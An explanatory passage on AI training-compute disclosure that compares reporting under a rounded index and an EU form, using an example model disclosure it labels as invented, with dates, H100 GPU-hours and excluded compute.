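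The invented example below also contains the answers for both disclosure standards. "1 × 10² days and 9 × 10⁶ H100 GPU-hours" would satisfy the index, but from those rounded figures alone, the average number of chips in use could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 4,200. On the EU form, the same run would be reported as 120 wall-clock days and 366,000 H100-days. The form, including the version for national authorities, also asks for a description of the period measured, which the example's first paragraph provides.

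> We trained this model from scratch from 2 March to 29 June 2026, counting from the first step of pre-training to the last step of post-training. This took 120 days of continuous time, including six days (10 to 15 April) when training paused and the cluster did other work. Pre-training ran from 2 March to 30 May and used 8,064,000 H100 GPU-hours (4,000 chips for 84 days). Post-training ran from 31 May to 29 June and used 720,000 (1,000 chips for 30 days). The total is 8,784,000 H100 GPU-hours, an average of 3,050 chips over the 120 days. The hours come from our scheduler logs and include crashes, repeated steps and idle reserved chips. The total excludes an abandoned run in February (400,000 H100 GPU-hours), synthetic data generation (150,000) and testing (250,000). It also excludes research shared with our other models, which we don't divide between models. We tested checkpoints and then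 the final weights from 15 June to 20 August. We released the model on 28 August, 60 days after training ended, with no changes to the weights after training.
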